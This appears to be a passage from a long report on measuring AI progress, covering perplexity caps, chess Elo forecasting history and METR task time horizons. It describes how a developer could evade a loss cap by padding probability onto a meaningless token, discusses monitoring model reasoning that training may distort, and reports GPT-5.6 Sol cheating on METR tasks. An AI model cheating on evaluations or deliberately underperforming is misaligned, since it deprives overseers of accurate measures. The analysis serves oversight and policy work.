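| Error per byte | 0.190 | 0.195 |

Developer B's model looks far better per token, and a limit of 0.70 would stop B but not A. Yet A's model predicts the code slightly better. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes removes the distortion, because the text has the same number of bytes however a developer splits it. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* makes an equivalent correction by converting one model's score to the other's tokens:

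*corrected log-perplexity of B = log-perplexity of B × B's tokens ÷ A's tokens*

In the example, this gives 0.60 × 325 ÷ 250 = 0.78, which is correctly worse than A's 0.76. In reply to the objection, several OpenAI employees said that Pachocki had not made a detailed proposal and that such an adjustment is easy, which is true of the arithmetic.

The same problem may affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. If the newer method produced 5 percent fewer tokens from the same code, GPT-4o's score of about 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.86 on the older scale. That would be a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91, and the change in method would partly explain why the graph looks flat in those years.

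Counting bytes doesn't solve the problem of private test sets. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, explains that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores are not comparable because each company tests its models on its own code. If one company's code is full of standard, repetitive passages, any model will predict it more easily. A public test set would be the same for everyone, but it would soon end up in training data.

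Even a secret test set shared by all developers would favour models whose training data resembled it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on public datasets released between 2019 and 2025. Because the training data differed, they compared the models on ten benchmarks rather than by their loss on a fixed text. They found that better data had reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better model designs and training methods. Choosing data well is therefore a large part of real progress, but it also makes loss on any single kind of text hard to interpret.

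Some evidence suggests that the choice of text matters less than might be expected. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov tested open-weight models on web pages, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three correlated strongly. The correlation was weaker for some individual datasets, so a broad test would be safer than one that used only a single company's code.

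A developer can still follow its own progress. Mowshowitz thinks the trend within one family of models matters most at first, and following that trend doesn't require scores to be comparable across companies, though setting a common limit does.

### More ability at the same loss

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to basing limits on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing software.

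Text-prediction error can miss substantial differences in capability between models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have roughly equal pretraining losses but different capability scores. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal index, as reported by The Rupture Brief and by Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
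|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same | 149 |

The models o1 and o3 learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Log-perplexity doesn't measure this reasoning, because it scores only the base model's immediate prediction of each token.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities across the industry began to improve faster at about the time developers adopted more reinforcement learning and let models use more computation while answering. Three of its four measures showed the acceleration. The exception was a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

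According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, OpenAI's models account for most of the speed-up in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled that year, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. But OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat in 2024. Someone tracking only log-perplexity would have seen stagnation during one of the largest advances of the decade, followed by a sudden acceleration in 2026.

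Ivanov tried to measure how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one he measured the log-perplexity of the base model, corrected for differences in tokens. He then fitted a simple equation:

*capability = constant + a × log-perplexity + b × release date*

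Capability here is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is the value of *b* (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so the improvement at equal loss was 52 percent of that rate (interval 35 to 75 percent).

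About half of the progress in open-weight models was therefore separate from improvements in loss. The equation also partly supports Pachocki, because log-perplexity and release date together explained 90 percent of the variation in capability. A forecaster who knows both can estimate a model's ability fairly well, at least within this group.

The 52 percent figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Nineteen models are a small sample, and results changed more when Ivanov restricted the analysis to a single developer. Release date also reflects everything that changed over those 18 months. For example, if some developers trained their models on answers from stronger closed models, part of the yearly gain would depend on progress in those closed models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

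### What developers would do under a cap

Ivanov concludes that, if the result applies, a cap on log-perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Models would gain about 14 points in two years under a cap. The open-weight frontier would otherwise gain that much in a little over one year, so a two-year cap would delay progress by about a year.

Even that is probably optimistic, because Ivanov's models come from a period when developers were also free to improve pretraining. A cap would give developers a reason to move money and researchers to reinforcement learning, which would then improve faster than it has so far. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path."

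Pachocki describes one such danger in *An Alien Mind*, where he writes that a model which starts with apparently well-meaning thoughts can learn to bend them when training pushes it hard enough toward difficult goals. But he also argues that developers can monitor the ability a model gains from written reasoning, as long as they don't train the reasoning itself to look good. Ability from better pretraining is harder to monitor in this way. The case for a cap on loss therefore depends on which is riskier, a smarter base model whose thinking is less visible or a weaker one that developers have pushed harder with reinforcement learning. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published evidence that settles this.

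Research could also continue under a cap. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that developers would use the time to find better training methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, added that these methods would accumulate, so a developer that stole or inherited them could advance suddenly once somebody broke the cap. He would rather limit computing power or delay deploying new models.

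The compute thresholds in current laws weaken as algorithms improve, whereas a threshold on log-perplexity applies to the result of training, however much compute the developer used. For this reason, one METR employee considered perplexity much better than compute alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure. Unlike compute, however, log-perplexity can only be estimated until the model has been trained.

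Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room to address many of these problems. Developers could combine a limit on loss with limits on reinforcement learning or on measured abilities. The agreement would then no longer depend on a single number, but developers would have to negotiate each limit.

### Scoring badly on purpose

Developers usually want their models to look capable, but a cap on capability would reward them for making their models look weak. Kaplan considers log-perplexity easy to game. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it can be extremely capable in every other way.

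A developer could get past a limit with a less conspicuous trick. Suppose a model's log-perplexity is 0.70 and the limit is 0.76. The developer makes the model always give 6 percent of its probability to a meaningless token that never appears in real text. This cuts the probability of every correct token by 6 percent, which adds −ln 0.94, or about 0.06, to the average error and raises it to 0.76. Anyone who uses the model can set it to ignore the meaningless token, which restores its original predictions exactly.

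Stein-Perlman made the same general point, that a developer could easily raise perplexity while hardly reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game than a base model's perplexity. That seems right if the developer wants to look better, since improving predictions on secret and varied text takes real progress. His argument is much less reassuring if the developer wants to look worse, because any model can be made to do worse on a test.

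An outside evaluator with access to the base model could detect the meaningless token by looking at the probabilities, and could choose test texts the developer had never seen. Subtler changes might take more work to find. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post raises the possibility of evaluators who work inside AI companies. OpenAI did not propose outside checks in either of its two November essays. Without such checks, a developer would measure its own model on its own code and report whether it had to stop.

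## Chess ratings as a measure of machine intelligence

A chess program can raise its rating only by beating opponents who are trying to beat it, so the rating is much harder to inflate than a company's test on its own code. Researchers followed these ratings for 40 years as programs rose from beginner's level to world championship strength. Several forecasters used them, or their knowledge of the field, to predict the first victory over a world champion to within three years. But many people also wrongly expected that a machine that played so well would be intelligent in general.

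### The Elo rating

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that most chess federations use. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)*

Here *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a 200-point gap, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−0.5</sup>) = 0.76, so the stronger player should score 76 points in 100 games. If there are no draws, this is a 76 percent chance of winning each game. Players gain rating points when they score more than the formula predicts and lose them when they score less.

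A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average tournament player about 1,500, a master 2,200 and a grandmaster at least 2,500. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2,882 in 2014.

### Why chess seemed to require intelligence

In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He chose chess because it has exact rules and a clear goal, and is neither trivial nor too difficult. He also argued that a chess-playing machine would force people either to accept that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon went further in 1973, writing that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor."

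Ratings added to the appeal of chess. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, notes that chess programmers could demonstrate steady progress in numbers, while researchers working on language or reasoning had no comparable measure. Shannon cared less about playing strength. According to Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, he hoped chess would lead to methods for more important problems.

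### Forty years of ratings

The table shows how leading programs improved.

| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 |
| 1967 | Mac Hack | about 1,500 |
| 1979 | Chess 4.x | just over 2,000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,203 |
| 1988 | Hitech | just over 2,400 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2,552 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | about 2,850 (estimate) |

The early figures are rough. The 1957 figure comes from a chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998), and AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), could not find its source. Creative Computing (1984) reported the rating that made Belle the first program to reach the rank of US master. Deep Blue played too few games to earn a rating, so Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, estimated one from the quality of its moves, with a margin of error of ±190 points.

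A straight line through the ratings of Mac Hack and Belle rises by about 44 points a year and reaches 2,800, roughly the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, around 1997. Deep Blue beat Kasparov that year. The close agreement in dates is partly luck, since a line through the ratings of Bernstein's program and Belle reaches 2,800 in 1994.

### Forecasts of the date

In 1957 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, a forecast that proved 30 years too early. They had no trend to extrapolate, because programs had only just begun to play full games. In a later email discussion (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called this forecast and three others "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

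David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, made the best-known bet on computer chess in 1968. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how he beat the computer scientist John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet £500 that none would, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7.

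Despite winning, he was not a reliable forecaster. In 1973 he guessed that no program would become an International Master before 2000 and wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, according to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. Hitech passed 2,400, the rating required for International Master, in 1988. Experts on a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a machine would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

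Later forecasters could use decades of ratings. The online discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993) includes a date that Levy read from a graph of past ratings. It also includes the results of a survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players. Hans Berliner, who led the Hitech project, made his forecast in a newspaper report, *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date forecast | Error |
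|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | by 1967 | 30 years early |
| Levy, from the graph | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Berliner | 1989 | by 1992 | 5 years early |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu (survey) | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Larry Kaufman (survey) | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Survey median | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| Survey mean | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy's own answer (survey) | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
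| Robert Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

The survey mean leaves out anyone who answered "never," as at least one person did.

Levy's graph was much more accurate than his own later judgment. Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, had also been closer in 1989, when he predicted 2000. He moved to a later date after struggling for years to get his program to tell when an isolated pawn was a strength and when it was a weakness. The problem was real, but it delayed computers much less than he expected. Experts who know every unsolved problem can easily overestimate how long those problems will delay progress that has been steady for decades.

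The forecasters of the late 1980s also had an easier task than Simon and Newell. They were looking less than 12 years ahead, and a machine had recently beaten a grandmaster. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a machine could do this before 2000, and he answered "No way", but Deep Thought did it ten months later.

Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996 but lost the match. In May 1997 it won the rematch by 3½ points to 2½. That score corresponds to a rating lead of about 60 points under the Elo formula, but six games are far too few to show which player was stronger. Regan estimated that Kasparov's moves in the match were at a level of 2,585, well below his usual level. AI Impacts dates the first program with a higher rating than any human to 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902. By that stricter test, the survey mean of 2005 was the best forecast in the table.

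### Rating points per doubling of speed

Ratings rose steadily largely because of how chess programs search. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman et al., 1990) describes how a program lists the legal moves in a position, then the replies to each move, and so on to a certain depth. The program scores the final positions, for example by counting pieces, and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Each extra ply (one move by one player) multiplies the number of positions by about 38, or by about six if the program skips lines of play that can't change the result. Exponential growth in computing speed therefore adds depth at a steady rate.

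In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess computer Belle, tested versions of it that searched to different depths against one another. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reports that each extra ply of search depth added about 200 points up to a rating of 2,000, and less above that. The table gives this and other findings as points per doubling of speed.

| Evidence | Points per doubling |
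|---|---|
| Belle below 2,000 (200 points for six times the speed) | 77 |
| Deep Blue team's planning rule (200 points for ten times the speed) | 60 |
| Programs from 1957 to 2019 (242 points for ten times the speed) | 73 |
| Common belief among programmers | 60 |
| Change of test computers in Sweden, 2008 | 0–30 |

The lower figure for 2008 suggests that added speed improves very strong programs less. Hsu and colleagues overestimated the benefit of speed when they planned Deep Thought's successor. They expected it to examine a billion positions per second instead of 750,000, which would add four plies and therefore 800 points, for a rating of 3,400. They thought it might beat Kasparov as soon as 1992. Deep Blue eventually examined 200 million positions per second, which by the same rule should have given it a rating of about 3,200, well above Regan's range. Berliner's team had made the opposite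 mistake in 1990, concluding from its experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future.

The figure of 242 points comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which found that differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in programs' ratings. But software improved over the same decades, so some of the gains attributed to computing power probably came from better programming. Regan describes a test in which a modern program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware 50 times as fast. A forecaster who tracked only computing power would have missed that progress, just as Cotra underestimated progress in algorithms.

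Ratings may also have a ceiling. Suppose a program draws one game in ten against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. Its score is 5 percent, which corresponds to a gap of about 510 points under the Elo formula, so no opponent can earn a rating further above the program's than that by playing it.

### What Deep Blue could not do

Deep Blue had 480 chips designed for chess and an evaluation function that its builders had tuned with the help of grandmasters. Hassabis notes that it would have needed complete reprogramming to play noughts and crosses (*Demis Hassabis reviews “Deep Thinking”*, 2017). He recalls that leading computer scientists had for decades expected that once a machine could play chess competently, machines would soon surpass people at everything else.

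Deep Blue's method depended on features of chess that most work lacks. A chess program can list every legal move and give a position a useful score by counting pieces. A translator has no such list of possible sentences, and no simple count shows whether a translation is good. Recognising a face in a photograph involves no opponent whose replies a program could search. More chess chips would not have helped Deep Blue do either task.

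The method did not even work for other board games such as Go, which has up to 361 possible moves in a position, far too many for the same kind of search. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19.

McCarthy, who had bet on chess computers in 1968, was disappointed by how they won. Researchers often called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

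McCarthy thought programmers had given up ideas that harder problems would require. Early programs considered only promising moves, and one Soviet program rejected moves that resembled earlier mistakes. People also divide a position into parts and analyse each separately. McCarthy imagined chess on an 8-by-32 board, where people would play almost as well as before but programs could not search deeply.

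This is a form of Goodhart's law. The ratings still measured chess strength accurately, but once winning tournaments became the goal, researchers chose the methods that won soonest. Ensmenger argues that this drew effort away from more general research. But McCarthy's complaint was too sweeping in one respect. Selective search, one of the ideas whose loss he regretted, later returned in new forms because it won games.

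### The case for games as AI research

Later game-playing systems did contribute to general methods. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved by playing against itself. Hassabis, whose company DeepMind built it, argued that its learning methods could be useful far beyond Go. He had an interest in saying so, but DeepMind soon used a more general version, AlphaZero, to learn chess and the Japanese game shogi as well. Kasparov cited AlphaZero as evidence that chess was still useful for studying thought. Reinforcement learning, the approach behind both systems, has since become a standard part of training language models.

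AlphaZero's chess rating in 2017 was just below 3,500, close to those of the best conventional programs. A forecaster therefore could not tell from the ratings alone that AlphaZero's method had much wider uses, and had to know how the programs worked.

Prost instead defends chess as an indicator of how computers would change ordinary life. In 1987 Kasparov used a database to find 192 of his opponents' games in about ten minutes, a search that could have taken his trainers days. By 1992, before most people had heard of the internet, players were meeting opponents online. These were early signs of changes that later reached many other activities, but they came from how people used computers, and no program's rating reflected them.

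### Forecasting a score and forecasting what it stands for

Levy's graph was good evidence that a program would play at Kasparov's level by the mid-1990s. It was no evidence that such a program would have the general intelligence people associated with great chess players, though the two forecasts were easy to confuse.

The chess forecast was unusually easy to make because the target was on the same scale as the trend. Kasparov had a rating, so forecasters knew how much programs had to improve. Nobody knows what level of training compute or log-perplexity corresponds to transformative AI.

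The second forecast depended on a link between chess and other abilities. People can hold a conversation and learn a new job whether they play chess well or badly, and a program can play well without being able to do either. This was already clear in 1983, when Belle played better than the great majority of tournament players but could not understand a sentence.

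## The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR tests AI models on many kinds of software work and reports each model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. This measure covers a wider range of abilities than a chess rating, which shows little beyond how well a program plays chess. In November 2026, the longest horizons were about one working week.

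### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task while METR times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An AI model attempts each task several times, with tools for writing and running code. An automatic test decides whether each attempt succeeded.
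3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at any task length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50 percent.

The curve is

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>β</sup>)*,

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.

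Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths, with these made-up results.

| Human time | Successes in 100 attempts | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94 | 94 |
| 15 minutes | 85 | 80 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 50 |
| 4 hours | 25 | 20 |
| 16 hours | 6 | 6 |

The best fit has an *h* of 60 minutes and a *β* of about 1. The model succeeded in only 40 percent of its attempts at one-hour tasks, but its horizon is still one hour because the curve uses the results at all five lengths. METR (2026) gives a formula for other success rates:

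*horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>*

For 80 percent, this is 60 × 1/4 = 15 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts about two hours, not to how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so many of its failures would remain if it were run again.

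### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster takes eight hours. People made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers had to estimate the human time for 21 tasks.

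"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks," published in March 2025, reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later version of the paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, around mid-2029. At the faster rate of 2024 and early 2025, it would reach one month around 2027.

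Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). In early 2026 METR therefore added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which brought the total to 228. *METR Time Horizons*, an independent analysis of the new figures, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling about every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

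METR's further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added even longer tasks and found that the exponential trend had continued. According to press coverage summarised by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is still about 3.6 months.

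| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

These figures come from different versions of the task set, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

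Even forecasters who followed the measure closely expected slower progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 hours, the length of a working week. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. By March, Cotra (2026) considered her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

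### Why forecasters prefer it to economic data

METR usually needs only a few weeks to test a model, so the time horizon changes before most companies use it. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the longest time horizon grew roughly 20-fold, while economic growth stayed normal.

Task length is also easy to understand. Most people know what a colleague can do in a week, but not what a log-perplexity of 0.76 means. Ordinary benchmarks usually become too easy within a few years, but these tasks range from seconds to many hours, so one chart can include both GPT-2 and models that can complete tasks thousands of times longer.

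These advantages have made the chart influential. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which described the chart as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

Forecasters can also put a target on the same scale as the trend, as they could in chess. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as the target, partly because new employees often start being productive after about that long. They could not rule out that an AI system with a one-month horizon would transform society, even at 50 percent reliability. But this target is an informed guess rather than a measurement like Kasparov's rating.

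### Success at 80 percent

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. In the original study, 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones but doubled at almost the same rate. If that pattern holds, a forecaster who requires 80 percent success should expect each milestone about eight months later than one who requires 50 percent, at the recent pace.

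AI systems may take far longer to reach much higher reliability. The philosopher Toby Ord explored a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an AI system is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. Its 80 percent horizon is then about a third of its 50 percent horizon, and its 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. A system with a two-hour 50 percent horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks shorter than two minutes.

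METR has not measured 99 percent horizons, because that would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could skew the results. The choice of curve is also hard to test. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both METR's curve and an exponential one to a set of mathematics problems. Both curves produced almost the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size.

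Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that even the 80 percent figures overstate current ability about tenfold, because METR's curve describes tasks of typical difficulty for their length. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones pull the average success rate down. A model would succeed at 80 percent of a mixed set only if the tasks were much shorter. This matters to employers, who can't assign only tasks of typical difficulty.

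### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a follow-up study, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, so no single figure can describe what AI can do in general.

Growth rates can also differ between sets of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. Part of the difference arose because the people who estimated how long the SWE-bench problems take humans set the times too low for the easiest ones.

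In some fields, a time horizon is hardly meaningful. When METR tested models on questions about videos, the time a person needed was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed. Researchers at MIT found a similarly weak link across a broad range of labour-market tasks. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts this finding with METR's evidence that AI can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. If length barely predicts success, AI should improve at short and long tasks at the same time, and workers should see a more gradual change.

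### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic test of success, and most jobs have neither. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness," such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks.

The people METR timed were also new to each task. On some problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A 40-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced employee only two to eight hours.

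The November 2026 update included work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates the best attempts at designing tests "borderline above the bar," compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are improving at this work too, though a few ratings aren't enough to measure how fast.

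Other employers have had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He calculated 80 percent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and reported that estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

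The gap is probably real, but Naam's ratios exaggerate what it implies about METR's measurements. He compared the companies' data with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than with horizons METR had measured for those models. If the companies also judged task length by how long their own staff would need, the difference between contractors and maintainers could account for a factor of 5 to 18. That would leave a factor of 2 to 8 for messiness and other causes.

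### How precise are the horizons?

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. It found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper also reports that 29 percent of the tasks lack valid human times and use an expert's estimate instead.

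They criticize the individual horizons more than the trend. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time, the results followed METR's chart almost exactly.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by allowing for errors in the human times. Systematic errors as large as the differences between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting the people who failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler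 could not test for this.

Even a reliable estimate of past growth doesn't determine future growth. Moss fitted four growth curves that matched METR's data equally well. The time horizon reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if growth is exponential, but could do so as early as mid-2028 if growth is faster than exponential.

Thomas Kwa, the study's first author, accepted part of the criticism. In a January note for METR (2026), he wrote that he still believed the core results, but that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. METR also tested other statistical methods and found that most gave results within its published intervals. The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of method. This is a fair defence of the trend, but it does little to help anyone who needs to know whether a particular model's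 horizon is 10 hours or 30.

### The ceiling

METR estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so a few successes or failures could change the estimate substantially. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

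The next month brought a different problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | about 71 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Cheating made little difference when models could do only short, simple tasks, but the figures now span a 24-fold range. That is more than four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the recent pace.

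Longer tasks are harder to create. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. Timing 20 one-month tasks in this way would take more than 13,000 hours of work, over five times as long as all the human attempts in the original study. People might also fail or give up, and few month-long projects are self-contained enough to test automatically.

The human times for the longer tasks in the November update are therefore mostly estimates. The title of METR's report says that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure." Matt Putz, one of its authors, said that tasks requiring judgment are especially hard to quantify. The time horizon gave forecasters a clear signal while models were progressing from tasks that take seconds to tasks that take hours, but it has become less precise as models approach the task lengths that matter most for transformative AI.

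### A doubling every month

In the spring of 2026, one forecaster worked out what would happen if horizons started to double every month. Anthropic's internal capability scores suggested that its models had improved up to 4.28 times as fast as before in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Those two months would then count as about 8.6 months of normal progress, or 2.86 doublings at the earlier rate of one every three months. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, this gave Mythos Preview a horizon of

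12 × 2<sup>2.86</sup> ≈ 87 hours.

Seven monthly doublings would follow by the end of the year:

87 × 2<sup>7</sup> = 11,136 hours.

That is more than five years of full-time work. The forecaster thought this unlikely and suspected that Mythos Preview was an outlier. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend.

The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 is about 280 times the working week that METR reported in its November update. Both of the scenario's assumptions appear to have been wrong. Its starting point of 87 hours was above the top of METR's interval for Mythos Preview, and GPT-6 Astra had still not reached 87 hours months later. Its pace of one doubling a month was also too fast, since even from 16 hours, seven doublings would have led to 2,048 hours, or about a year of work.

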